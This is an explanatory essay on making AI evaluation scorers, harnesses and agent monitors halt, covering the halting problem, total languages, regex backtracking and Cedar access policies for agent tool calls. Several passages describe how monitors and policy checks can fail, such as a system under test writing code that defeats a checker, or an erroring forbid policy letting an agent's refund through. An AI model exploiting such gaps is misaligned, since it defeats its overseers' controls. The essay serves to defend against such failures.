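# Guaranteeing that AI evaluation and monitoring code halts

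## What it means for an evaluation program to halt

People who build or test AI systems measure them with other programs. One program sets the tasks, another marks the answers, and a third may monitor the system while it works. These programs are useful only if they return a result, such as a mark or a verdict. A program *halts*, or terminates, when it finishes after finitely many steps. No general method can determine whether any given program halts. Engineers therefore write in languages whose programs all halt, prove that a particular program halts, or stop a run that has gone on too long.

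The *scorer* is the program that turns a system's output into a mark. The *harness* runs the tasks, calls the scorer and collects the results. A *monitor* observes a running system and returns a verdict on each event or action. A *judge model* is a language model used as a scorer or monitor, usually because no simple rule is adequate.

### One coding task and three places to hang

Coding benchmarks are the clearest case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The scorer runs the model's code on the tests and compares the results with the expected ones.

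Take an invented problem of this sort: write a function that returns the sum of the decimal digits of an integer, ignoring its sign. A model submits this Python code:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    total = 0
    while n != 0:
        total = total + n % 10
        n = n // 10
    return total
```

On 482, the loop runs three times and the function returns 14, but on −7 the loop runs forever. Python rounds integer division down, so −7 // 10 gives −1, −1 // 10 gives −1 again, and `n` never reaches zero. A scorer that calls the function on −7 and waits for the result will never halt either. Tests that include no negative numbers will miss this bug.

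An evaluation can also hang because of the sandbox. Harnesses usually run a model's code in an isolated environment, which can fail to answer a request even when the code is harmless. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes this failure from code that runs too long. The example in UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a page of the Inspect documentation, runs a file called `solution.py` with a 30-second timeout. When the timeout fires, the sandbox software can report either that the command overran its deadline, which counts against the submitted code, or that no response came back, which does not. In the second case, the command "may or may not still be running".

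Suppose the task also awards marks for clear code. Tests cannot measure clarity, so the scorer sends the code to a judge model. A scorer in UK AISI's *Tutorial* does this for mathematics. It prompts a model to judge whether two expressions are equivalent and computes the mark only once the reply is complete, so if the reply never arrives, there is no mark. A scorer halts only if everything it calls and waits for also halts, so it can hang even if its own code contains no loops.

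### Four different claims

"The evaluation code terminates" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a program halts on one particular input, which a single completed run proves. A program that halts on *every* allowed input is called a *total program*, and completed runs cannot prove that a program is total when the allowed inputs are unlimited. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained on traces of running code, notes when discussing its training data that nobody can observe non-termination in a finite trace, or feasibly establish termination on all inputs by listing traces. Whether a program is total also depends on which inputs are allowed. `digit_sum` would be total as it stands if the problem had promised only non-negative integers.

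A *time bound* is a stated upper limit on running time or steps. A program can halt without meeting any useful time bound. *CWM* gives the example of a function that runs for 7.5 million years on the input 42 and then returns. Any practical timeout would fire first, but the function does halt, and the paper's scoring gives a model no credit for answering that it doesn't. Coding benchmarks check a time bound rather than halting. The original HumanEval allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) instead limited each test to 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is larger. If the reference takes one second, the limit is four seconds, so a correct solution that takes five will fail.

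A program is *partially correct* if every answer it returns is right, even if it returns none. It is *totally correct* if it is partially correct and also halts on every allowed input. As submitted, `digit_sum` is partially correct because it never returns a wrong sum. The table compares it with a repaired version, which removes the sign of `n` before the loop, and with a version that returns 0 for every input.

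| Claim | As submitted | Sign removed first | Always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on 482 | yes | yes | yes |
| Halts on every integer | no | yes | yes |
| At most 20 passes through the loop on every integer | no | no | yes |
| Partially correct | yes | yes | no |
| Totally correct | no | yes | no |

The repaired version fails the third row because it needs one pass per digit and integers can have any number of digits. It does have a bound that grows with the length of the input, which is often enough for a scorer if something also limits that length. The lazy version halts quickly on every input but gives the wrong answer on almost all of them, so a proof that a scorer halts does not show that its marks are right.

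### Halting per event

A monitor does not fit this scheme directly, because it should keep running as long as the system it watches does. Its work on each event must halt, however. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes a runtime monitor as an automaton, a device with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events come in. Here the events are an AI agent's tool calls. One example is a rule against sending summaries of a user's email to outside addresses. While the calls comply, the automaton stays in a compliant state and the agent carries on. If a call breaks the rule, the automaton moves to an error state and the monitor alerts the user or ends the workflow.

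Such a monitor must reach its next state and its verdict after finitely many steps, from every state and for every possible event. This is easy to see if the automaton is a finite table, because the monitor looks up one entry. It is much harder to see when developers write the policy in ordinary language and have a language model enforce it, a practice that Meijer also mentions, because each verdict then has to wait for the model to generate text. A time bound matters more in monitoring than in scoring. If the agent's call waits for the verdict, a slow monitor stalls the agent, and if the call does not wait, the action may be over before the verdict arrives.

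A monitor that halts on each event may still never reach a final verdict on the whole run. It can report a violation as soon as the agent sends a forbidden email, but no finite number of permitted emails shows that the agent will never send one.

### Why no program can check halting in general

The harness cannot inspect submitted code before running it and reject exactly the programs that will not halt. That would require solving the *halting problem*, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. The result that no program can do this goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, although the name dates only from the 1950s.

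1. Suppose that someone has written a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, and that correctly returns "yes" if program `p` halts on input `x` and "no" if it does not.
2. Write a second program, `contrary(p)`, which calls `halts(p, p)`, so that `p` receives its own text as input. If the result is "yes", `contrary` enters an endless loop. If the result is "no", it stops at once.
3. Run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns "yes" for this case, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns "no", `contrary` stops. The result is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot be the program that step 1 supposed.

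The theorem rules out a single program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. It does not rule out determining this for any particular program. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but no procedure can eventually confirm every case of non-halting. If one existed, we could alternate between running it and running the program itself until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would, and this would decide the halting problem.

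The limits on deciding whether programs halt also apply to judge models. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the argument to AI systems that are both accurate and trusted, and shows that none can decide halting for every program and input. A variant of its theorem covers programs that provably halt although the system cannot determine that they do. Random sampling does not remove the limit either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether an AI-written program may run, and shows that a randomised classifier that is right with probability at least two-thirds on every program could be turned into a deterministic one.

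*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis, extends the result from halting to almost any question about what a program computes. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. The digit-sum task illustrates why. For any program `a` and input `i`, we can build a submission that first runs `a` on `i`, discards the result, and then computes the digit sum by the repaired method. This submission solves the task if and only if `a` halts on `i`. A scorer that could always tell correct submissions from incorrect ones would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. This is one reason scorers use only a handful of tests. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `while`,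 which are easy to decide.

Whether a program halts on every input, a property called totality, is harder still to establish. Pérez-Acle gives a construction that takes any program M with a fixed input and builds a new program that, on input *n*, runs M for *n* steps. If M has halted by then, the new program loops forever; if not, it returns 0. The new program therefore halts on every input exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could confirm totality whenever it holds could also confirm non-halting whenever it holds, and no procedure can do that. Running a program cannot refute totality either, because a run that has not yet returned may just be slow. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem for single inputs would not decide totality for all programs, because each question about totality contains infinitely many questions about single inputs. A well-known small example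 is the Collatz loop, which halves an even number, replaces an odd number *n* by 3*n* + 1, and stops at 1. Nobody has proved that it stops for every positive starting value.

### The finite-memory objection

The halting problem is undecidable for ideal machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so it is possible in theory to decide whether a program running on one halts. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If a deterministic program runs for more than 2^*m* steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long therefore settles whether it halts.

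The number of possible memory states is too large for this to help in practice. One megabyte is eight million bits, which have 2 to the power of eight million possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A real computer will also end the call `digit_sum(-7)`, but only when it runs out of memory. The first pass through the loop adds 3 to `total` and every later pass adds 9, so the program does not repeat a state before then. At ten million passes a second, `total` needs about 6,500 years to outgrow its first eight bytes.

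Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that reads a program's code can be both always right and always quick. For any checker that decides whether a program performs a forbidden operation within *T* steps, a short program can call the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore run for roughly *T* steps on that program, and the same holds for checking whether a program returns an answer in time. For programs with *m* bits of state, the number of steps required rises to the order of 2^*m*. Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with *T* ranging from 8 to 1,024. Only the checker that simulated the program for all *T* steps was ever right.

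These are worst cases, and ordinary code may be much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, excluding those whose behaviour the analysis could not determine, a test run of 128 steps caught every forbidden operation. I would not rely on that figure for evaluations, because language models do not choose instructions at random, and a system under test may benefit from code that defeats the checker.

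### Three ways round the result

Each workable approach achieves only part of what the theorem rules out. One is to restrict the language so that every program written in it halts. Such *total languages* suit the scorer and the monitor, because their developers can choose the language. They help less with the submitted code, unless the task requires the model to use one.

Another approach is to keep the ordinary language and prove halting case by case, with "unknown" as a permitted result. Such a tool must never give a wrong answer, but always returning "unknown" would meet that standard, so a useful tool must also return it rarely. For `digit_sum` on non-negative integers, the proof is that `n` shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. This makes `n` a *ranking function*, the usual evidence that a loop ends. For −7, the loop provably never ends, because `n` reaches −1 and stays there.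 *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on this task with C programs, under the rules of an established software-verification competition. A model that predicts non-termination must also supply a witness, a formal description of the endless run, which gives an evaluator evidence beyond the prediction itself. The paper also finds that performance tends to fall as programs grow longer and more complex.

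The remaining approach is the *cut-off*, which stops a program once it has used up its allowance of steps (its *fuel*) or of time (a *timeout*). An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows 15 minutes for a whole task and 3 minutes for any one shell command, so that a single stuck command cannot use up all the time. A cut-off needs no proof and works on code in any language, but it shows only whether the program finished within the limit, not whether a program that was stopped would eventually have halted.

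Someone writing a scorer can usually only impose a cut-off on the sandbox and the judge model, because they can't rewrite either one or prove things about it. The timer also has to run outside whatever might hang. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's Docker sandbox has one timer inside the container to end a command that runs too long, and another on the host in case the container software stops responding.

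## Languages in which every program halts

A total language guarantees that every program halts by limiting how programs can repeat steps. Its compiler, which checks a program's text and translates it for the machine, rejects any program that breaks these limits. Looser limits let programmers write more kinds of programs but make the compiler's check harder.

### Four restrictions on repetition

The strictest rule bans loops and recursion (functions that call themselves). Each instruction then runs at most once, so the number of steps cannot exceed the length of the program. Such a program can compare a multiple-choice letter with the answer key, but not two texts of arbitrary length. Some practical rule-checking is also possible under this restriction. Cedar, a language for access policies, has no loops, and eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, originally allowed none.

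A looser rule permits loops if the number of passes is fixed on entry. Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), defined a language of this kind, usually called LOOP. Its registers hold non-negative integers of any size. Three instructions change them, by copying one register to another, adding one, or setting a register to zero. The other two, `LOOP X` and `END`, enclose a block that runs as many times as the number in X when the loop begins. This program therefore doubles X:

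```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Every program halts because the number of passes through a loop is fixed when the loop starts. If the machine reread X on each pass, a loop that kept increasing X could run forever. A block without loops finishes, a loop around it repeats it a finite number of times, and the same reasoning applies at each further level of nesting.

LOOP programs compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which are built from simple functions by substitution and by a scheme that defines *f*(*x*, 0) directly and *f*(*x*, *y* + 1) from *x*, *y* and *f*(*x*, *y*). They include multiplication, exponentiation, the *x*-th prime and nearly every other function used in ordinary arithmetic. The Ackermann function is a standard exception, which Wikipedia's *LOOP (programming language)* also gives. It is total, but it grows faster than any function that a LOOP program can compute.

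A scorer that compares an answer with a reference fits this rule easily. Here it is in Python, restricted to loops whose count is known in advance:

```python
def same(answer, reference):
    if len(answer) != len(reference):
        return 0
    mark = 1
    for i in range(len(reference)):
        if answer[i] != reference[i]:
            mark = 0
    return mark
```

Python works out `range(len(reference))` once, before the first pass, so the loop runs once per character. LOOP has no instruction for leaving a loop early, so the function keeps reading to the end even if the first character is wrong.

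Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a total language that repeats by recursion alone. Each recursive call must receive a part of the original argument, such as the rest of a list after its first item, or *n* when the argument was *n* + 1. Data are finite, so a function can take them apart only finitely often. The same scorer looks like this:

```
same :: [char] -> [char] -> nat
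same []       []       = 1
same (a : as) (r : rs) = if a == r then same as rs else 0
same _        _        = 0
```

The pattern `a : as` splits a list into its first item and the rest, and the recursive call uses only the rest of each list. This version stops at the first mismatch. The last line handles texts of unequal length, and without it the function would not be total.

Turner adds two more rules. A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as input, because a program could use them to apply a function to itself and loop. Built-in operations must also return a result on every input, so Turner sets 0/0 to 0. A scorer that divides tests passed by tests run would then halt and award 0 when no test ran, which would hide a fault in the harness.

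Turner's functions can take and return other functions, so his language can express more functions than LOOP. It contains Kurt Gödel's System T, a calculus that expresses every function whose totality is provable in first-order arithmetic, including the Ackermann function. However, some familiar algorithms need rewriting. Fast exponentiation halves the exponent at each call, and *n*/2 does not count as a part of *n*, so Turner converts the exponent to a list of binary digits and recurses on the list. Quicksort also breaks the rule, but a tree-based sort makes the same comparisons and follows it. Turner's impression is that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already follow the rule, though he concedes that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is hard to express naturally.

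A programmer can fit any algorithm with a computable bound on its steps into the scheme by adding a counter that starts at the bound and falls by one at each call, a technique Turner calls a sledgehammer. The essay *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) objects that encodings of general recursion in such a weak language always hide such a timer, and that the resulting programs run much more slowly than they should.

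The loosest of the four rules accepts recursion on any *well-founded* measure, meaning any quantity that cannot fall forever. Euclid's algorithm then needs no disguise. A scorer could use it to accept 6/8 where the reference is 3/4, by reducing both fractions:

```
gcd a b = if b == 0 then a else gcd b (a mod b)
```

The remainder `a mod b` is smaller than `b`, so the second argument decreases at every call and cannot drop below zero. That argument serves as a ranking function for the recursion, just as a ranking function would for a loop. The programmer must prove that the measure decreases, and sometimes that it is well-founded, and the compiler must check the proof. Turner rejected this approach because he wanted a language for first-year students that kept programs and proofs separate. Languages built for checking proofs, such as Agda and Lean, allow it.

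### Programs that respond forever

A monitor should not halt while the agent is still working, which seems to rule out writing it in a total language. Turner raises the same problem for operating systems and addresses it by separating *data*, which are finite, from *codata*, which may be infinite. A list of test results is data, and a stream of events that may never end is codata.

The rules for the two are mirror images. A recursive function on data must take its argument apart. A function that produces codata may call itself without limit, provided that it delivers a piece of output before each call. In Turner's notation, where `<>` puts an item at the front of a stream, a monitor can be written as follows:

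```
watch :: state -> colist event -> colist verdict
watch s Conil     = Conil
watch s (e <> es) = verdict s e <> watch (next s e) es
```

`Conil` marks the end of the stream, if it has one. `verdict` evaluates each event, and `next` updates the monitor's state. Both are ordinary total functions, so each incoming event gets a verdict after finitely many steps, however long the stream continues.

If the developer wants output only for violations, the function must skip permitted events until it finds a forbidden one. The rule rejects this version because the function never delivers its next item if the agent behaves well forever. A monitor can avoid the problem by emitting "no violation" for each permitted event. Turner has the same problem with the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists the prime numbers. To write it as codata, he has to code in a bound on the distance from one prime to the next.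 The compiler can enforce all this without help from the programmer, and Telford and Turner, in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, require such automatic enforcement for both data and codata.

### What every total language leaves out

However loose its rules, a total language cannot express every total function, as long as a program can check whether a given text obeys them. The proof is a *diagonal argument*:

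1. Generate all possible texts, shortest first, and keep those that the compiler accepts as functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. This produces a list *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, containing every such function in the language.
2. Define *d*(*n*) = *P*ₙ(*n*) + 1. To compute it, find the *n*-th program, run it on *n*, and add one. The run always halts because the language is total, so *d* is a total function.
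3. If some program in the language computed *d*, it would appear in the list as *P*ₖ for some *k*. Then *P*ₖ(*k*) would equal *P*ₖ(*k*) + 1, which is impossible.

Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, states this in one line. Step 1 needs the condition about checking because the set of all total Python programs includes a program for every total computable function, but no compiler could recognise its members.

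The same argument shows that the language cannot contain its own interpreter. An interpreter is a function *u*(*p*, *x*) that takes a program *p*, encoded as a number, and an input *x*, and returns the result of running *p* on *x*. If the language could express *u*, it could also express the function *u*(*x*, *x*) + 1. That function would be encoded as some number *n*, and on input *n* it would have to return one more than it returns. The interpreter is nonetheless total, since every program it runs halts. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, describes this as a limit on proof, because a programmer can state within the language that its evaluator terminates but cannot prove it there.

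If developers write a scorer in a total language and ask the model to answer in the same language, every submission halts, but the scorer cannot include a general interpreter for the submissions. Turner suggests a hierarchy of languages, each able to interpret the ones below it. This would work for evaluations if the scorer's language were one level above the submissions' language. He also points out that a total language can express its own compiler. The harness could then run the compiled submission outside the scorer's own program, and it would halt because the submission followed the language's rules.

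Neither remedy helps with submissions in Python. Running an arbitrary Python program is not total, so a total scorer can only run it with fuel. Choosing the amount of fuel is hard even for programs that certainly halt. *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) presents an interpreter for System T, written in System T, that takes fuel as an extra input. The paper also shows that no System T program can calculate from a program's text how much fuel will always be enough.

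### An apparent exception

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed calculus in which every program halts. The diagonal argument against such an interpreter relies on applying a program to its own text. In the paper's system, the type of a program's representation depends on the program's type, and the type checker rejects the self-application that would lead to a contradiction.

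How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Bauer, 2016) shows that practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition. Bauer calls his own construction an abuse of that definition, says it lacks the good structure of Brown and Palsberg's, and concludes that the field needs a better definition.

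*The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) has the more useful result for scorers. Brown and Palsberg assume that something outside the interpreter has already checked the program's type. Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter that receives every program in one common format, as a string or number, checks the types itself and reports an error if they are wrong. The diagonal argument then applies again, even for F-omega, given a helper function that joins the texts of a program and its input. A scorer is in this second situation because a model's submission arrives as plain text and may contain type errors, so the typed self-interpreter does not solve the scorer's problem.

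### Longer programs

Total languages can also require much longer programs for the functions they can express. Manuel Blum's 1967 size theorem implies that no computable function bounds the difference. For example, some function has a program of at most *n* characters in a general language, but its shortest program in the total language has more than 2^*n* characters. The same holds for any computable rate of growth in place of 2^*n*.

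The proof reuses the diagonal argument. A Python program can list all programs of up to 2^*n* characters in the total language. On input *x*, it runs the *x*-th listed program on *x* and adds one to the result, or returns 0 if the list has no *x*-th program. It only has to contain an interpreter for the total language and the number *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* characters. The total language can also express the function this program computes, because only finitely many of its values differ from 0 and a table can hold them. Any program for it in the total language must be longer than 2^*n* characters, because the function differs from each listed program on at least one input.

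Functions like this are constructed to prove the theorem, and marking answers doesn't require them. For a scorer that compares texts or adds up test results, the two versions of `same` are better evidence of program length, and the total version is short enough.

### Halting is not speed

A total language gives no useful time bound by itself. This LOOP program starts with 1 and doubles it N times, one unit at a time:

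```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

For N = 100, the inner loop performs 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1 additions. At a billion additions a second, that takes about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A machine with a built-in doubling instruction would need 100 steps. Ritchie gives a more extreme case in *Program Structure and Computational Complexity*, a draft of his doctoral thesis. A few lines of Fortran-like code set J to 1, then replace J with 2^J a total of N + 1 times. For N = 4, the result takes several pages to write out.

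One can at least read a bound on a LOOP program's running time from its text. Meyer and Ritchie define a series of functions in which each comes from repeating the one before. The first three are roughly 2*x*, 2^*x*, and a tower of *x* twos. A program with *k* instructions and loops nested *n* deep takes no longer than the *n*-th function applied *k* times to the largest input. The doubling program has loops nested two deep, so its bound comes from repeated exponentials. Meyer and Ritchie write that a program that really needed the time the seventh function allows "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because on any input larger than two it would outlast the Milky Way.

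Scorers meet the gap between halting and speed in a much more ordinary place, when they extract the final answer from a model's response. Most do this with a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes the text to look for. Suppose that a developer expects a whole number, perhaps with commas, and a full stop:

```
Answer: (\d+,?)+\.
```

Here `\d+` means one or more digits, `,?` an optional comma, and the outer `+` one or more repetitions of the group. A *backtracking* matcher, such as the one in Python's standard library, tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text and returns to its last choice when that fails. If a response contains 40 digits and no full stop, the matcher tries every way of splitting the digits into groups before it reports failure, and looks for the full stop 2^40 − 1 times, or about 1.1 trillion. The search is finite, so the matcher does halt, but at ten million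 attempts a second it takes some 30 hours, and each further digit doubles the time.

An *automaton-based* matcher turns the pattern into a machine with a fixed set of states. It reads the text once from left to right, tracking every state the machine could be in. Different ways of grouping the same digits lead to the same states, so the matcher does not repeat the work. Its running time is at most proportional to the length of the text times the size of the pattern, or a few hundred steps for this response. Google's RE2 library and Go's standard regular expression package work this way.

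The price is some expressive power. RE2 does not support backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part exactly. Answer extraction rarely needs them. A developer who must keep the backtracking matcher can often remove the ambiguity from the pattern instead:

```
Answer: \d+(,\d+)*,?\.
```

This pattern accepts the same texts, but a run of digits now matches it in only one way, so the 40-digit response fails after about 40 attempts. Both matchers halt on every pattern and text, so a proof of halting would not have helped the developer choose between them.

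### Questions that stay undecidable

Some properties of programs remain undecidable even in a language where every program halts. A small change to Pérez-Acle's construction for totality shows this. Let *f*(*n*) simulate M for *n* steps, as before, but return 0 if M has halted by then and 1 if it has not. The number of simulated steps is fixed on entry, so *f* is primitive recursive. It returns 0 for some *n* if and only if M halts. A method that could decide, for every primitive recursive function, whether it ever returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

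Each value of *f* is computable, but no total language can express an unbounded search for an *n* where *f*(*n*) = 0.

A developer might want to know whether a scorer ever gives a mark of zero, or whether its old and new versions always agree. The same construction shows that no program can decide either question for all LOOP programs. The function *f* returns 1 on every input exactly when M never halts, so a program that could decide whether any two LOOP programs always agree could also decide whether M halts. A cap on the length of answers makes both questions decidable in principle, because it leaves finitely many answers to try, but there are usually far too many to try in practice.

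A LOOP program can run much faster than the nesting of its loops suggests. For example, a program that sets T to zero and then loops T times over a large block finishes at once, whatever the block contains. Meyer and Ritchie prove that for loops nested three or more deep, no procedure can always tell whether a program belongs in a faster class than its nesting indicates.

### Is halting sold as safety?

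On Hacker News, user1138 argues that work on formal verification and AI safety presents total languages as a guarantee of safety, when they guarantee only that programs halt. User1138 adds that a program may stop at the wrong point with the wrong output, and that by Rice's theorem no method can decide whether it does. Another user asks in reply who has claimed that termination implies safety, since user1138 names nobody. The second user also says that Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, and that some total languages do have decidable properties.

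The version of `digit_sum` that always returns 0 illustrates why the warning is sound. The argument from Rice's theorem is weaker. Its conclusion mostly holds for languages as strong as LOOP, because of constructions like *f* above, but a question that is undecidable across all programs may be easy to settle for a particular program. For example, induction on the length of the answer proves that the recursive `same` returns 1 exactly when the two texts are equal. Totality makes such proofs simpler. Turner's example is that *e* − *e* = 0 holds for every numerical expression *e* in a total language, whereas in an ordinary language *e* might never produce a number.

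The reply is right about weaker languages, and some of them are useful. For regular expressions without backreferences, a program can decide whether two patterns accept exactly the same answers. According to Wikipedia, if LOOP gains an instruction that subtracts one, its programs without nested loops correspond to the functions definable in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no general multiplication. A program can decide whether any given statement in that theory is true. A scorer that awards three points per test passed and two per style rule met can be expressed in the theory, so a tool could determine whether any combination of results gives a mark above 100.

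With one more level of nesting, a program can multiply two variables. A general method for deciding whether a function ever returns zero would then also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every such equation, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. A developer who wants the language to guarantee more than halting must therefore restrict it much more tightly than halting requires, or prove the extra property separately for each scorer.

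## Restricted languages and checkers used for monitoring

Amazon Web Services (AWS) restricted Cedar, its open-source language for access policies, much more tightly than halting requires. AWS designed Cedar for specifying what each user of an application may do, and now also uses it in AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents, for controlling which tool calls an agent may make. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the policy service evaluates every request that goes through the gateway before the tool can run. The agent waits for this evaluation, so it has to halt quickly. The policies don't apply to calls that reach a tool by another route.

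### What Cedar leaves out

A Cedar policy cannot run general loops, define functions, change stored values, read files or use the network. The grammar in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines a condition as a single expression built from constants, request fields, comparisons, logical connectives, if-then-else and a few set operations. The evaluator computes the parts of an expression and combines the results. Each part is shorter than the whole, so evaluation ends for the same reason that recursion on the rest of a list ends.

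A few operators do repeat work. `containsAll`, for example, looks up every member of one set in another, but both sets are finite and the policy cannot add to them. Groups can belong to other groups, so a program that followed membership links in badly formed data could loop forever. In Cedar's formal semantics, each user or group comes with a complete set of the groups above it, so a membership test is a single look-up and follows no links.

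### One refund policy

This refund policy comes from AWS's documentation, with some names shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refunds"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

A request has a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which here holds the arguments of the tool call. Cedar's documentation describes how the authorizer reaches a decision:

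1. It compares the request with the policy's principal, action and resource. If one of them does not match, the policy does not apply.
2. If all three match, it evaluates the conditions. The result is true, false or an error.
3. Once it has evaluated every policy, it combines the results. If any `forbid` policy is true, the decision is Deny. Otherwise, if any `permit` policy is true, the decision is Allow. If no policy is true, the decision is Deny.

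Suppose `refund-agent` asks to refund $320. All three conditions hold and no `forbid` policy exists, so the decision is Allow. For a $500 refund, the last comparison is false, so the decision is Deny. If the principal has no username, `hasTag` returns false and the evaluator skips the rest of the condition. Without the `hasTag` test, `getTag` would look for a missing tag and raise an error.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a nearly identical policy for a rule that limits refunds to "$500 or less". That code also has `< 500`, so although it halts, it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500.

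### When a forbidding policy raises an error

If a policy raises an error, the authorizer skips it. A comment in Cedar's source code explains that the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist". This is the cautious outcome for a `permit` policy, because a permission that fails to evaluate grants nothing. For a `forbid` policy it removes a protection. Suppose that the developer adds a rule against refunds on old orders:

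```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

If the agent's call omits `orderAgeDays`, this policy raises an error and the authorizer skips it. The `permit` policy then allows the $320 refund, however old the order is. The blog One Cloud Please repairs a similar policy by testing for the field first. Here the repair looks like this:

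```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
  context.input has orderAgeDays &&
  context.input.orderAgeDays <= 90
};
```

A call without the field now fails the `unless` test, which makes the `forbid` policy true, and the decision is Deny.

Cedar's *validator* can find the original mistake before anyone uses the policy. It compares the policy with a schema, a description of the fields that requests may contain, and reports any optional field that the policy reads without checking that it is there. Validation is optional in Cedar, but in AgentCore, AWS runs the schema checks even if the developer chooses to ignore all other findings.

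Valid policies can still raise errors. According to Cedar's documentation, validation rules out only "most kinds of evaluation error". Arithmetic can still overflow, because Cedar's integers have 64 bits and a result that does not fit raises an error. Suppose that one policy permits refunds of any size and another forbids them when `context.input.amount * 100 > 50000`, to express the limit in cents. If an agent enters 10^17 dollars, the multiplication overflows, and the authorizer skips the limit and permits the refund, though the payment system would presumably reject such a sum. Comparing the amount directly with 500 avoids the overflow. Putting the limit in the `permit` policy, as AWS's example does, is safer, because an error there prevents the policy from granting permission.

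Cedar's designers decided against denying every request on which any policy fails, because an application with 100 working policies might then deny everything once someone added a faulty 101st. The authorizer lists the failed policies alongside its decision, so the application can override an Allow.

### What the Lean proof covers

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that, to check the design, the team wrote the evaluator, the authorizer and the validator twice, as a model in Lean and as production code in Rust. Lean accepts a recursive definition only if the recursion is well-founded, so every function in the model is total. The paper lists "Cedar functions always terminate" among the properties the team proved.

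To meet this requirement, the team had to write its own versions of Lean's standard sets and maps, with 244 lines of code and 681 lines of proofs. A Cedar value can be a set or record that contains other values, and Lean would not accept a definition of such values that used the standard versions. The work also exposed a bug in the definition of the validator, which could run forever on some input. According to the paper, this bug would have been difficult to find by testing.

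AWS's customers run the Rust code, which the proof does not cover. The team generates millions of random inputs and checks that the Rust code and the Lean model return the same results, running each group of tests for six hours a day. These comparisons and related tests of the Rust code found 21 bugs. The testing is good evidence that the Rust evaluator behaves like the model, but it is not a proof. The parser, which turns a policy's text into an expression, has no Lean model.

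The team could have avoided this gap by deploying the Lean code itself, which took a median of 6 microseconds per authorization in the tests, against 10 for Rust. The team decided against this because few developers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and faults in the C code it generates would be hard to trace. The team also found that tools for proving properties of Rust code directly could not yet handle a program like Cedar.

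### Linear time "in common cases"

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* claims that policy evaluation "terminates in O(n) time in common cases". O(n) means that the time grows at most in proportion to *n*, but the post does not define *n* or the common cases. Cutler and colleagues report more specifically that most of Cedar's operators take constant time and those that loop take linear time.

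However, a policy can use a looping operator many times. If it applies 100 `containsAll` tests to a set of 10,000 members, the evaluator may need a million look-ups. Doubling both the number of tests and the size of the set quadruples the work. The time is therefore linear in either the length of the policy or the size of the data when the other is fixed, but not when both grow.

Cedar doesn't limit the size of policies or other inputs. Its security guidance recommends a maximum length for policies that untrusted users submit, and a bound on other inputs, so that they don't exhaust memory. In AgentCore, the developer writes the policies but the agent supplies the arguments of each tool call, so a developer who needs a time bound must limit the size of those arguments too.

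### What the other restrictions are for

Cedar omits some features for reasons other than halting. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed two operators that would test the members of a set, for example to require that all port numbers in a request are at least 8000. Such tests always halt on a finite set. The team accepted the proposal in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024 because the team's tools could not analyse policies that used the operators.

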